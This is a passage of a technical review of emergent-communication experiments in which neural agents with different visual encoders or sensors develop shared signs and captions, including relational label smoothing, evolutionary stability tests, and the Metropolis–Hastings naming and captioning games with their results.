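Each picture shows one object in a computer-generated room. The objects come in four colours, four sizes and four shapes, which makes 64 classes, such as "tiny red cube". The wall, the floor and the object's orientation also vary, so two pictures of a tiny red cube can look quite different.

Ohmer and colleagues trained each encoder to name the class of the object. Normally, the training target gives the correct class a weight of 1 and the other 63 classes a weight of 0. Their method, relational label smoothing, moves some of this weight to related classes:

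y = σ × y_r + (1 − σ) × y_0.

Here y_0 is the normal target, y_r spreads a weight of 1 evenly over the related classes, and σ is the share of the weight that moves from the correct class to the related ones. For a colour bias, all objects of the same colour count as related. A tiny red cube has 15 related classes, so each receives 1/15 in y_r. With σ = 0.6, the correct class keeps a weight of 0.4 and each related class gets 0.6/15 = 0.04. This trains the network to give overlapping outputs for all red objects, which makes their features more similar.

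The same method produced a size bias and a shape bias. For a balanced encoder, Ohmer and colleagues averaged the three versions of y_r and raised σ to 0.8. A class that shares two attributes with the correct one then gets a target value of about 0.036, and a class that shares one gets half as much. They trained a default encoder on normal targets.

All five encoders classified more than 97% of test pictures correctly among the 64 kinds of object. To check the biases, Ohmer and colleagues used RSA to compare each encoder's features with templates in which objects are similar if they share an attribute.

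| Encoder | RSA with colour | RSA with size | RSA with shape | RSA with all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Colour bias | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.44 |
| Size bias | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.44 |
| Shape bias | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Balanced | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.68 |

The default encoder already had a strong colour bias, perhaps because it receives each picture as red, green and blue values. An unmanipulated encoder is therefore not necessarily neutral.

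### What agents with frozen encoders talk about

In the game, the speaker sees a picture of the target. The listener sees another picture of the same kind of object, along with two distractors, so random guessing succeeds a third of the time. Each message is three symbols from a vocabulary of four, so there are 64 possible messages, one for each kind of object.

Ohmer and colleagues measured how much the messages *M* reveal about an attribute *a* with the score

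E(a, M) = 1 − H(a | M) / H(a),

where H(a) is the uncertainty about the attribute before the message and H(a | M) is the uncertainty that remains after it. With four equally likely colours, H(a) is two bits. The score is 1 if the message settles the colour and 0 if it gives no information about it.

When both agents had the same encoder, they talked mostly about the attribute that dominated their perception. The score, averaged over the default encoder and the three with a deliberate bias, was 0.87 for the dominant attribute and 0.47 for the others. Agents with the balanced encoder spread their information more evenly across the attributes.

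The next table shows how often the agents won, followed by the score averaged over the three attributes. Each figure is a mean of twenty runs. For comparison, two default agents won 95.9% of games with an average score of 0.68.

| Bias | Both agents have it | Only the speaker has it | Only the listener has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 92.9% / 0.60 | 92.2% / 0.59 | 94.7% / 0.67 |
| Size | 91.4% / 0.53 | 91.7% / 0.58 | 96.2% / 0.71 |
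| Shape | 93.9% / 0.60 | 94.7% / 0.66 | 96.6% / 0.74 |
| Balanced | 96.8% / 0.74 | 95.4% / 0.69 | 96.1% / 0.69 |

(In the last two columns, the other agent has the default encoder.)

All of these success rates are high, but the game is easy. An agent that named only the target's colour would win about 78% of games, because a distractor seldom has the same colour. One that also named the size, but not the shape, would win about 95%.

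Perceiving differently had no consistent effect on success in this experiment. A speaker with a colour bias and a default listener won 92.2% of games, slightly fewer than two agents with a colour bias and clearly fewer than two default agents. But a default speaker and a listener with a shape bias won 96.6%, more than two agents with a shape bias and at least as many as two default agents. Two agents with the same strong bias tend to neglect the same attributes, whereas a mixed pair has some reason to mention both colour and shape. Mahaut and colleagues' mixed pairs had trouble with unfamiliar pictures. The success of some mixed pairs here doesn't contradict that, because the test pictures showed the same 64 kinds of object as the training pictures.

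The speaker's perception influenced the messages more than the listener's did. Compared with pairs in which both agents had a colour, size or shape bias, attribute scores differed by 0.10 on average when only the speaker had the bias and by 0.19 when only the listener had it. The listener still had some influence. For example, default listeners led speakers without a colour bias to convey more about colour.

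Agents with the balanced encoder adapted to the narrower perception of default agents. When a balanced agent played with a default agent, in either role, the messages were mostly about colour, and the scores differed by about 0.01 from those of two default agents. The balanced agent could have described colour, size and shape more evenly, so a frozen encoder doesn't guarantee that an agent's messages reflect its own perception.

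The main pattern remained when Ohmer and colleagues enlarged the vocabulary and added distractors. Their score measures what the messages reveal about colour, size and shape, which makes it a measure of conceptual content in this report's terms. Here it also indicates fit to perception, because they built the differences in perception from those same attributes.

### When the encoders can learn

In the second part of the study, a default agent could change its encoder while playing. It either learned the language of a trained speaker that no longer changed or developed a language with a partner that was also learning. To keep the learning encoders from discarding everything the game didn't require, they were still trained to name the 64 classes, and training reduced the sum of the errors from both tasks.

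The default agent came to represent the attributes described in the messages more clearly. When its partner was biased towards size or shape, its colour bias weakened and its features reflected the partner's preferred attribute better. RSA between the partners' features rose in every pairing except those in which both had started with a colour bias. When both agents could learn, the speaker's bias affected the listener more than the listener's bias affected the speaker.

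The default agent also came to represent the three attributes better overall. Its RSA with all three started at 0.44 and rose to an average of 0.52 when the agent learned a fixed language, and to 0.54 when the agent was the listener in a pair that developed its own language. Default speakers in such pairs gained slightly more. Partners with a shape bias helped most, bringing the average to 0.56, compared with 0.53 for default partners. The default encoder represented shape worst, so a partner that perceived differently could make up for a weakness. But the changes were moderate, and the averages stayed well below the balanced encoder's 0.68.

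Without continued naming practice, the agents still adopted their partners' emphasis, but their overall representation of the attributes no longer improved. Pairs that developed a language together focused increasingly on colour, which mostly displaced shape even when one partner had started with the balanced encoder. Agents can thus become more alike by losing distinctions, much as Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents drifted away from their input together.

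### Fitted captions and altered perception

An agent's captions can match its perception either because the agent chose captions that suit its perception or because its perception changed to suit the captions. Ohmer and colleagues observed both processes, and measuring only at the end of training can't distinguish them.

The earlier example with red and blue balls and cubes shows why. Captions that named only the colour had a fit of 0.87 to A's perception and 0 to B's, because B gave more weight to shape. Suppose B's encoder could learn, and B used these captions until its features gave colour the same weight as A's did. The captions' fit to B's perception would rise from 0 to 0.87, even though the captions stayed the same. Transfer from A to B would rise by the same amount, although A would have learned nothing about how B originally perceived the objects.

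Whether this convergence counts as success depends on the purpose. If two robots only need to cooperate, it may be useful for them to perceive more alike. But if one robot is there for its sensitivity to shape, a common language that weakens this sensitivity is counterproductive. Convergence also makes private-structure bias hard to interpret, since the bias measures what is left of each perception after subtracting what could be predicted from the other, and less is left as the two converge.

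Researchers can separate the two processes by keeping a copy of the original encoder and measuring fit against both versions, or avoid the problem by freezing the encoder.

### Which perceptions would spread?

Perception can also change over generations if agents that communicate well are more likely to survive or be copied. Ohmer and colleagues used a test from evolutionary game theory to examine which of their encoders would persist under such selection.

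Imagine a large population in which every agent has encoder *t*, apart from a few newcomers with encoder *t′*. Because newcomers are rare, nearly everyone's partner has encoder *t*. If r(x, y) is the success of an agent with encoder *x* when its partner has encoder *y*, then *t* is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative *t′*,

r(t, t) > r(t′, t), or r(t, t) = r(t′, t) and r(t, t′) > r(t′, t′).

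In other words, newcomers must do worse than residents when paired with residents. If they do equally well, they must do worse when paired with each other. Agents take both roles, so a mixed pair's success rate is the average over its two role assignments. The success rates above give the following comparison with default newcomers.

| Encoder of the residents | Two residents | A resident and a default newcomer |
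|---|---|---|
| Colour bias | 92.9% | 93.5% |
| Size bias | 91.4% | 94.0% |
| Shape bias | 93.9% | 95.7% |
| Balanced | 96.8% | 95.8% |

Default newcomers could spread in each of the first three populations, but not among balanced agents. The default encoder also narrowly passes the test, since two default agents win 95.9% of games and a default agent paired with a balanced newcomer wins 95.8%. Only the balanced encoder's stability was statistically significant.

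The balanced encoder might have won because it emphasised more attributes than the others. To rule this out, Ohmer and colleagues built encoders that each emphasised two attributes, and changed the game so that one attribute no longer mattered. In one version, colour didn't matter, so the speaker's target could be red and the listener's yellow. In every version, the only stable encoder was the one that emphasised the two attributes that mattered.

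The test shows whether a population would keep an encoder once every agent had it, but not whether the population would come to share it in the first place. Each pair had also trained together from the start, so newcomers never had to learn an established language. The agents only communicated, so the result doesn't account for other demands on perception, such as guiding movement.

### Same sensors, different categories

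Older work on colour naming shows that agents with identical sensors can still categorise colours differently. In *Coordinating Perceptually Grounded Categories through Language*, Steels and Belpaeme (2005) simulated populations of ten agents that looked at 1,269 standard colour chips. All agents converted light into the same three-dimensional colour space, but each formed its own categories in that space.

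At first the agents did not communicate. Each had to find a category that applied to one of four chips and not to the other three. After 1,000 games they nearly always succeeded, but their categories still differed. On a scale where 0 means identical categories, agents from the same population scored between 9.2 and 9.8, and agents from different populations between 10.1 and 11.3. Having the same sensors, learning rule and surroundings had made their categories only slightly more alike.

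Simulated evolution worked better within a population. Steels and Belpaeme encoded the categories in each agent's genes, kept the more successful half of each generation and added mutated copies of the survivors. The difference within a population fell to 0.4 or less, but separate populations still differed by 3.7 to 6.3 because each had settled on one of many workable sets of categories.

Communication is a faster way to coordinate. In the guessing game, the speaker names a category that singles out one chip, and the listener has to find it. If the listener picks the wrong chip, the speaker points to the right one, and the listener adjusts its vocabulary and categories. Steels and Belpaeme concluded that this process can coordinate a population's categories even when the colours form no natural clusters. Here too, the language changes how an agent sorts what it perceives, although the colour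 space stays fixed.

Jameson objected in a commentary that the model leaves out much of the variation among people who categorise colours. Steels and Belpaeme themselves cite genetic evidence that 15 to 20% of white women may have the potential for four types of colour receptor instead of three, and they point out that no two cameras are exactly alike.

In later experiments by Bleys and colleagues, the agents were robots that looked at the same coloured objects from different positions. Ohmer and colleagues report that the robots still developed successful colour names. Robots that could adapt their categories to a partner did better than robots that started with identical categories but could not change them.

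*Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* did not vary perception. Every agent in the population received the same ready-made features and trained its own small encoder on them. Listeners also learned to imitate the speaker's choice of symbol. On photographs of faces, this raised the chance that two agents would use the same symbol from 68% to 83%, while success dropped from 98.6% to 97.4%. Because imitation changed the agents' encoders as well as their use of symbols, some of the added agreement may have come from changes in how they represented the faces, but the study did not measure this.

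### Agents with unequal sensors

In *Decentralised Emergence of Robust and Adaptive Linguistic Conventions*, Botoko Ekila, Nevens and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when agents lack some of each other's sensors. Populations of ten agents talked about computer-generated scenes with three to ten objects. Up to twenty sensors measured properties such as an object's area, colour and position. Every agent could both speak and listen, and no agent could access another's measurements.

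For each word, an agent stores a typical value μ, a spread s and a weight w for every sensor it has. The word's match to an object with measurements *x* is

Σ (wᵢ / Σ w) × exp(−|xᵢ − μᵢ| / sᵢ),

which is high when the object is close to the typical values on the sensors that matter for the word. The speaker favours words that match the target much better than any other object and that have worked before. The listener picks the object that best matches the word. Afterwards, both adjust the word's meaning using their own measurements. One agent's word "demoxu", for instance, depended on three measures of area, and the agent used it for small spheres 73% of the time.

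The table gives the results after a million games. The last column measures agreement by how often the listener would have chosen the same word as the speaker.

| Condition | Success | Same word |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 sensors | 99.7% | 93.9% |
| 10 sensors, the same for every agent | 99.6% | 92.8% |
| 19 sensors, drawn separately for each agent | 98.5% | 89.7% |
| 10 sensors, drawn separately for each agent | 85.6% | 59.0% |
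| 10 sensors lost halfway, drawn separately for each agent | 90.0% | 66.6% |
| Large constant error in each sensor | 99.6% | 93.7% |
| Small random error in every game | 98.4% | 82.7% |
| Large random error in every game | 87.0% | 46.6% |

Ten sensors are enough if all the agents have the same ten, so the fall to 85.6% came from the mismatch between their sensors. Two agents with separately drawn sets have only five sensors in common on average. If a word depends on a property that the listener can't measure, the listener has to rely on other properties that correlate with it. The encoders in Ohmer and colleagues' experiment gave different weight to colour, size and shape, but each could still recognise all 64 kinds of object. This probably explains why a difference in perception did much less harm there.

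Agents that started with all twenty sensors and lost ten halfway did somewhat better than agents that never had those ten, evidently because the language they had developed earlier remained useful. Agents that lost a single sensor halfway were no more successful than agents that never had it.

Constant errors made almost no difference, even when they were typically as large as a sensor's whole range. An agent whose area sensor always reads too high also stores typical areas that are too high, so the two errors cancel. The differences between objects stay the same, as they did for agent C in the inverted spectrum example. Random errors can't cancel this way because they change from game to game.

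Agreement fell much more than success when the agents had different sensors. Botoko Ekila and colleagues attribute this to agents preferring words that suit their own sensors, which is plausible given how speakers choose words. But random errors reduced agreement even more among agents that all had the same sensors. Low agreement therefore doesn't show that each agent is describing the world as it perceives it. Testing that would require comparing each agent's words with its own measurements and with its partner's.

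## A captioning game in which each agent judges by its own perception

A shared reward can make a message useful even when it fits neither agent's perception. In Ben Zion and colleagues' example, agents won as many games with a code that paired each number with its opposite as with one that paired neighbours. A shared reward can also shift an agent's messages towards its partner's perception. Ohmer and colleagues' balanced agents talked mostly about colour when their partner had a colour bias.

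Ochiai and colleagues therefore removed the reward. They did not train the same agents on a referential game for comparison, because that would have brought the reward back. Their experiments can show how well captions fit each agent's perception without a shared reward, but not how much worse the fit would have been with one.

The way children learn gives another reason to drop the reward. In *Emergent Communication through Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game with Deep Generative Models*, Taniguchi, Yoshida and colleagues (2022) argue that games with explicit feedback do not resemble most of the situations in which children learn words. Infants do, however, learn early to attend to what another person is looking at, which psychologists call joint attention. In their naming game, both agents know that they are looking at the same object, and neither receives a reward. Joint attention also removes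 one of the usual reasons for communicating. The two cars in the earlier example would already be looking at the same vehicle and would only have to agree on its name.

### The caption as a hidden cause

The theory behind the game extends predictive coding, an influential account in which the brain constantly predicts sensory input and updates its model to predict better. Taniguchi (2024), in *Collective predictive coding hypothesis*, proposes that a society does something similar through language. Each person perceives only part of the world, and a language emerges that helps all of them predict what they perceive. Taniguchi also argues that language models seem to capture so much about the world without senses because the language they learn from already reflects what many people have perceived. The captioning game uses the mathematics of the hypothesis, but it works the same way whether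 or not human languages arose like this.

The idea resembles a medical diagnosis in which one doctor has a patient's blood test and another has the X-ray. Neither can read the other's results, but each can judge how well a diagnosis of pneumonia would predict their own, and the best diagnosis predicts both.

In the game, the caption takes the place of the diagnosis. Let *x* be the features that the speaker's encoder computes from an image, *y* the features that the listener's encoder computes, and *c* a caption. The model is

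p(c, x, y) = p(c) × p(x | c) × p(y | c).

Here p(c) is the probability of the caption before either agent has looked, and p(x | c) and p(y | c) describe what each agent can expect to perceive given that caption. The caption is a "hidden cause" of the features only in the statistical sense that knowing it helps to predict them.

The formula assumes that once the caption is known, one agent's features reveal nothing more about the other's. This is rarely true of photographs. If the caption conveys only that there is a dog, and the dog is black, both agents may register the colour, so their features are still related. The model would still treat them as independent evidence, so if an odd shadow makes a cat look like a dog to both agents, it counts the same mistake twice.

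Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa (2026), in *From joint attention to shared symbols*, derive the model from joint attention, which shows exactly where this assumption comes in. They start with the object instead of the caption. Because both agents look at the same object, certain pairs of features occur together more often than they would by chance. The strength of this link is

log [p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y))],

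which is positive when the two sets of features are more likely to come from one shared object than from two separate ones. If the world consists of categories, such as dogs and chairs, then p(x, y) is a sum with one term for each category, and the category can serve as a shared word. Up to this point the derivation for two agents is exact, given its assumptions about the world and the agents. To reach the simpler formula above, Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa then have to neglect whatever link remains within a category, such as the colour of the dog.

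### Deriving the acceptance rule

The agents want captions that are probable given both sets of features. This probability, p(c | x, y), is called the posterior. By Bayes' rule and the independence assumption,

p(c | x, y) ∝ p(y | c) × p(c | x),

where ∝ means that the two sides differ only by a factor that is the same for every caption. The first term depends on the listener's features and the second on the speaker's, so neither agent can compute the product alone. Even an observer with access to both agents could not easily compare every caption, because five tokens from a vocabulary of 100 allow ten billion of them.

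The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm is a standard way to draw samples from a distribution like this. It keeps a current caption, *c*, and repeatedly considers a proposal, *c′*. If the proposals come from a distribution *q*, it accepts *c′* with probability min(1, R), where

R = [p(c′ | x, y) × q(c | x)] / [p(c | x, y) × q(c′ | x)].

The two *q* terms correct for some captions being proposed more often than others. If this process runs long enough, it visits each caption in proportion to its posterior probability.

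In the game, the speaker's captioner makes the proposals. Substituting the expression for the posterior gives

R = [p(y | c′) × p(c′ | x) × q(c | x)] / [p(y | c) × p(c | x) × q(c′ | x)].

Now suppose that the speaker's captioner matches the speaker's own posterior, so that q(c | x) = p(c | x) for every caption. Then p(c′ | x) cancels q(c′ | x), and q(c | x) cancels p(c | x). Everything that refers to the speaker's features drops out, which leaves

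R = p(y | c′) / p(y | c).

The listener only has to compare how well the new caption and its old one predict its own features. The speaker's perception still matters because it determines which captions the speaker proposes and how often.

A case with two captions, "a" and "b", shows that the rule combines both perceptions correctly. The speaker's features favour "a" by four to one, so it proposes "a" 80% of the time. The listener's features favour "b" by two to one. Multiplying the odds gives two to one for "a", so the posterior probability of "a" is 67%. When the listener holds "a", the speaker proposes "b" 20% of the time and the listener always accepts, so it switches with probability 0.2. When the listener holds "b", the speaker proposes "a" 80% of the time and the listener accepts half of those proposals, so it switches with probability 0.4. Because the listener is twice as likely to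 switch from "b" to "a" as from "a" to "b", over many rounds it holds "a" two thirds of the time, which matches the posterior.

The speaker's preference prevails here because it is stronger. The rule does not give the agents equal influence, so when they perceive differently, the shared captions may follow the agent whose features distinguish more sharply between captions.

The example also shows why a listener must sometimes accept a caption that fits its features worse than the old one. If it never did, it would switch from "a" to "b" at the first opportunity and never switch back, so the speaker's strong preference for "a" would have no effect.

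In practice, programs use the logarithms of these probabilities. Suppose the listener's features have a log-likelihood of −12.0 under its old caption and −12.7 under the proposal. Then R = exp(−12.7 + 12.0) = exp(−0.7) ≈ 0.50, so the listener accepts the slightly worse caption about half the time. If the proposal were at −17.0 instead, the listener would accept it less than 1% of the time. If the original two values were swapped, R would be about 2 and the listener would always accept.

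### The naming game

Hagiwara and colleagues introduced a naming game with single signs for one particular probabilistic model, and Taniguchi, Yoshida and colleagues generalised it. They proved that the general version is a form of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm for a model that joins the two agents, even though neither agent can access the other's internal states. In theory, the agents do not have to take turns speaking.

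In one experiment, the agents looked at 10,000 handwritten digits, and agent B saw them rotated by 45 degrees. Another used photographs of ten kinds of fruit and vegetable, which B saw rotated by 25 degrees. Each agent compressed each picture into 12 numbers, a point in its feature space, and linked each of its ten signs to a bell-shaped cluster of points in that space. A sign predicted a picture well if the picture's point lay near the centre of the sign's cluster.

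The first score in each table cell measures how closely the signs matched the true categories, averaged over the two agents. The second measures how often the agents used the same sign. For both scores, 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

| Rule | Digits: categories / same sign | Fruit: categories / same sign |
|---|---|---|
| Listener judges each sign | 0.78 / 0.91 | 0.77 / 0.92 |
| Listener always accepts | 0.67 / 0.81 | 0.51 / 0.58 |
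| No communication | 0.67 / 0.04 | 0.65 / −0.08 |
| A central program uses both agents' features | 0.81 / – | 0.74 / – |

Agents that judged their partner's signs formed better categories than agents working alone, and did about as well as a program with access to both agents. Always accepting the partner's signs made the fruit categories worse than no communication, presumably because each agent also adopted its partner's mistakes.

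These agents' perception could change during the game because the clusters influenced how they learned to compress pictures. In a variant without this influence, communication still raised the category score from 0.62 to 0.72 for digits and from 0.55 to 0.65 for fruit.

Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa later froze the agents' perception completely. Two agents viewed ten scanned fruits and vegetables from cameras 60 degrees apart. Judging produced better categories and more agreement than always accepting. It also reduced a measure of misfit, mainly how badly the shared words predict the agents' features, from 24.8 to 23.8. This gain is small and was measured on the same pictures the agents had trained on. A central program made the agents agree more often, but tests showed no difference in its categories or misfit.

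In a simulation by the same researchers, the agents' perceptions differed more, with each agent receiving its own two-dimensional projection of objects in three-dimensional space. In all sixteen runs, the agents formed better categories when they judged than when they always accepted. However, Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa note that these experiments do not show that such games converge in general.

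### One round of the captioning game

Matsui, Yamaki and colleagues (2025), in *Metropolis-Hastings Captioning Game*, replaced the single signs with captions. Their agents already knew English, whereas Ochiai and colleagues' agents start with random weights in all the parts that handle text. In Ochiai and colleagues' version, a round has five steps:

1. Perceive. Each agent's encoder turns its own crop of the photograph into features.
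2. Propose. The speaker samples a caption from its captioner. The listener also samples one, which serves as its old caption.
3. Judge. The listener computes how well each caption predicts its own features and accepts or refuses the proposal by the rule above.
4. Learn. After going through all the training photographs, the listener trains on the captions it has chosen.
5. Swap. The agents exchange roles and repeat the process.

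To judge a caption, the listener uses its text encoder to predict where the image should lie in a 128-dimensional space and how uncertain that prediction is. A small trained layer maps the listener's visual features to a point in the same space. The likelihood is the density of the predicted Gaussian at that point.

The encoder is frozen, but training updates the layer that maps its features into the shared space. Training can therefore change which aspects of its perception an agent uses to judge captions. A caption may fit well in the shared space while leaving out much of the information in the encoder's features, so researchers have to measure fit against the original features.

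In the learning step, the agent practises producing the chosen caption from the image, matching images with their captions, and telling correct pairs from incorrect ones. The matching exercise resembles the listener's task in a referential game. But because the captions stay fixed, it trains the agent to read its captions rather than to choose ones that its partner can read more easily.

### Where the game departs from the theory

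The algorithm's guarantee applies to a long series of decisions about the same image, each starting from the result of the last. Ochiai and colleagues' listener makes only one decision per image in each pass through the photographs, and it starts from a new caption of its own each time.

In the example with two captions, a listener that starts from its own preference holds "a" 33% of the time. One decision raises this to 53%, but in theory it should be 67%. If the agents swap roles, the one that prefers "a" starts at 80% and falls to 73%. A single decision leaves each agent closer to its own perception than it should be in theory, which may help captions stay faithful but makes agreement harder. Training may narrow the gap, because an agent's new captions reflect what it accepted earlier. Matsui and colleagues' algorithm avoids part of the problem by letting the listener keep its caption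 from one round to the next.

The cancellation is also approximate. It requires the speaker to propose captions in proportion to how well they explain its features, but an untrained captioner produces them at random. Ochiai and colleagues tested this requirement on 512 images with their two DINOv2 encoders. For each image, they collected the agent's own captions and some captions of other images, then compared the probability the captioner gave each caption with how well that caption predicted the agent's features.

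At the start, the rank correlation between the two scores was −0.03, and the top-scoring caption was the same for less than 1% of images. After 40 passes through the training photographs, the correlation was about 0.77 and the top-scoring caption was the same for 65 to 70% of images. The improvement is substantial, but because captions of other images are easy to rule out, a high correlation does not guarantee that the scores rank two suitable captions in the same order. The listener often has to choose between such captions. Its decisions are largely arbitrary at the start, when the scores match least, so chance probably has a large influence on which captions survive.

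The way speakers sample captions also violates the assumption. At each position, the speaker considers at most the 50 most probable tokens, and only as many as are needed to cover 90% of the probability, so it can never propose some captions that the theory allows. Ochiai and colleagues therefore describe their rule as an approximate test of perceptual fit and do not claim that it samples from the exact posterior.

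In an earlier study, *Metropolis-Hastings Captioning Gameによる複数の視覚言語モデルのベイズ的統合*, Matsui, Yamaki and colleagues (2024) tested the rule on captions of known accuracy. They had the language model GPT-4 write 80 captions, 20 at each of four levels of accuracy, and tested each caption as a proposal against every other. The listener accepted 94.5% of accurate, detailed proposals when its old caption was unrelated to the picture, and 5.5% of unrelated proposals when its old caption was accurate and detailed. Matsui and colleagues concluded that the rule gives reasonable acceptance probabilities.

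Judging by their numbers, however, the rule also seems to have left too little to chance. When both captions had the same level of accuracy, the listener accepted exactly 52.5% of proposals, as expected if it always took the better-fitting caption. It would then accept half of the 380 pairs of different captions and all 20 pairs in which a caption was compared with itself, or 210 out of 400. In the examples that Matsui and colleagues give, the log-likelihoods differ by thousands between captions, so the chance of accepting a worse one is practically zero. As in the example with "a" and "b", the strength of the speaker's preference then has no effect once the speaker has made its proposal.

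### Two captioners with different training

In their first experiment, Matsui and colleagues (2025) trained one agent on COCO, whose captions people wrote to describe what is visible, and the other on CC3M, a collection of web images whose captions are often more abstract or mention things not in the picture. The agents then played 30 rounds of the game. The game used 15,000 images that neither agent had trained on, according to a Japanese account of the same experiment, *キャプション生成ゲームを通じた複数の視覚言語モデルのベイズ的統合* (Matsui, Yamaki and colleagues, 2025).

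The next table shows two scores. BLEU measures how many word sequences a caption shares with the human captions, on a scale up to 100. CLIP-Score uses a separate network, CLIP, to measure how well a caption matches the picture.

| Rule | COCO agent, COCO images | Web agent, COCO images | COCO agent, web images | Web agent, web images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 31.6 / 0.808 | 6.3 / 0.747 | 1.3 / 0.720 | 7.4 / 0.765 |
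| Listener always accepts | 9.6 / 0.747 | 26.5 / 0.772 | 4.2 / 0.705 | 1.6 / 0.717 |
| Listener judges | 20.8 / 0.788 | 17.5 / 0.783 | 2.3 / 0.735 | 3.5 / 0.768 |

When the agents accepted every caption, the web and COCO agents largely swapped styles, each at the expense of its own earlier style. When they judged captions, their styles converged and they forgot less. The Japanese account also reports the BLEU similarity between the two agents' captions, which rose from 3.0 before the game to 33.9 with judging, but only to 7.4 when the agents accepted everything.

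Agents that judge captions get higher CLIP-Scores in all four columns than agents that always accept them, but the scores may overstate the benefit. The judging uses a method designed for networks like CLIP, so it may select captions that CLIP rates highly.

In a second experiment, Matsui and colleagues used a measure that does not depend on CLIP. They divided COCO's 80 object categories between two agents, with only "person" given to both. One agent had learned about frisbees, for example, and the other had not. After the agents played the game on 15,000 other images, the researchers scored how accurately the captions named the objects in each image. The score combines the share of named categories that were in the image with the share of categories in the image that were named.

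| Agent or method | Score |
|---|---|
| The two agents before the game | 0.335 and 0.326 |
| Agents trained on all their partner's captions or word probabilities | 0.322 to 0.347 |
| Both agents' word predictions averaged for every caption | 0.368 |
| The two agents after the game | 0.404 and 0.394 |
| One agent trained on all of COCO | 0.480 |

The game closed a little under half of the gap to the agent trained on everything. The agents also did better than a method that runs both of them for every caption and takes 1.85 times as long. The agent that had not learned the frisbee category at first described an image of men with a frisbee as a baseball scene. An agent that had learned the category but accepted all its partner's captions began to write about baseball bats. After the game with judging, both agents mentioned frisbees.

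### Did the two agents perceive differently?

Both experiments varied what the agents had learned to write, but probably not their vision network. Matsui and colleagues describe differences in training data but mention none in the vision network. In the second experiment, they also averaged the two agents' weights as a comparison, which requires the agents to have the same architecture. Ochiai and colleagues list different vision networks as one way their own study departs from this work.

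The agents could still judge differently, because each had its own adapter, a small network that turns the features into probabilities. In the 2024 study, where the agents exchanged captions without further training, two candidate captions for a picture of a meal were "a sandwich and a salad are on a plate" and "my friend made this for me". The agent trained on web captions gave the first a log-likelihood of −51,687 and the second −58,470, so it preferred the first. The agent trained on COCO gave them −61,724 and −37,547, and ended up with the second.

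This is odd, because the COCO agent had learned from plain descriptions and had written the caption about the sandwich. Its captioner and its judgement did not match, although the derivation assumes that they do. The sentence about the friend also had the higher combined log-likelihood under the two agents, although a person would learn almost nothing about the picture from it. A caption can therefore score well on perceptual fit without having much conceptual content.

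Both agents began with English, so these experiments cannot show whether judging by one's own perception is enough to give meaningless tokens a shared meaning. To test that, Ochiai and colleagues started with untrained text modules and gave the agents different vision networks.

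## What happened to each agent's captions when the encoders differed

Ochiai and colleagues played the captioning game with three pairs of frozen encoders and kept everything else the same. In the identical pair, both agents had the same large DINOv2 network. In the milder pair, one agent had the large network and the other had a smaller version of DINOv2. In the DINOv2–MAE pair, one agent had the large DINOv2 network and the other had MAE, which was trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures.

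The text modules started untrained and had only two layers. Ochiai and colleagues trained the agents on about 118,000 COCO photographs, going through the set 40 times, and tested them on 5,000 others. They ran each pair from three random starting points and averaged the results. For comparison, they trained the same agents without communication: each agent rejected every proposal and learned only from its own captions.

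### Fewer captions in common

| | Identical pair | Milder pair | DINOv2–MAE pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA between the two perceptions | 1.0 | 0.417 | 0.074 |
| Agreement (RSA between captions) | 0.937 | 0.872 | 0.673 |
| Probe score across agents | 0.312 | 0.286 | 0.119 |
| Image-to-caption retrieval across agents | 92.3% | 87.6% | 59.0% |
| Caption-to-image retrieval across agents | 75.5% | 62.0% | 35.5% |
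| Shared captions | 78 | 47 | 11 |

Every score fell as the agents' perceptions diverged, but every score that Ochiai and colleagues compared with the no-communication baseline was higher with communication. Agreement without communication was below 0.05 in all three pairs, so even agents with nearly unrelated perceptions developed a partly shared code.

Chance is 10% for both kinds of retrieval, but repeated captions probably inflate the image-to-caption scores. In the two DINOv2 pairs, agents that never communicated scored between 20% and 34% on image-to-caption retrieval, while their caption-to-image scores stayed at chance.

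A simple benchmark helps to interpret the caption-to-image scores. Suppose a code has *K* equally common captions and the other agent reads each one perfectly. It still has to guess among the images that share the caption, so it picks the right image out of ten with probability

K/10 × [1 − (1 − 1/K)¹⁰].

This gives 20% for two captions, 38% for four, 62% for nine and 76% for sixteen. Agents in the identical pair therefore communicated about as well as if they had perfectly understood sixteen captions. The equivalent number was nine for the milder pair and just under four for the DINOv2–MAE pair. Agents in the milder pair used about 91 captions, so they evidently did not understand them perfectly.

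Ochiai and colleagues counted a caption as shared if both agents gave it to at least ten of the same test photographs. The milder pair had 39% fewer shared captions than the identical pair, but the captions were no vaguer. A typical one covered the equivalent of 8.7 kinds of object, compared with 9.5 in the identical pair, and its photographs were at least as close together in feature space. Mismatch may have removed the captions that suited only one encoder and left those that suited both. Ochiai and colleagues also consider whether mismatch made the captions more precise, but only one of the three runs showed a clear difference in that direction.

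In the DINOv2–MAE pair, a typical shared caption covered the equivalent of 20.7 kinds of object. It applied to 548 photographs on average, more than a tenth of the test set, though this number varied greatly between runs.

### Agreement without judgement

In the milder pair, Ochiai and colleagues tested whether the listener's judgement was necessary by replacing the acceptance rule. One replacement rule used a small classifier that each agent trained to tell whether an image and a caption belong together.

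| How the listener decides | Agreement | Probe score across agents | Caption-to-image retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares how well the two captions predict its features | 0.872 | 0.286 | 62.0% |
| Uses its matching classifier | 0.718 | 0.099 | 38.3% |
| Accepts everything | 0.774 | 0.037 | 15.8% |
| Accepts at random, at the normal rate | 0.011 | 0.009 | 10.0% |
| Refuses everything | 0.042 | 0.039 | 9.8% |

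Agents that accepted everything agreed fairly well, but were left with only about 3.5 distinct captions on average. Each listener copied the speaker, and the rule did not favour captions that fitted one picture over captions that could go with any picture. Agents that accepted proposals at random adopted about as many captions as agents using the normal rule, yet their captions conveyed almost nothing. The benefit of the normal rule must therefore come from which captions the listener accepts, not how many.

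When Matsui and colleagues had their English-speaking agents accept everything, the agents largely swapped styles instead of collapsing in this way. One likely reason is that they kept training on captions saved from their original training, which agents that start with meaningless tokens don't have.

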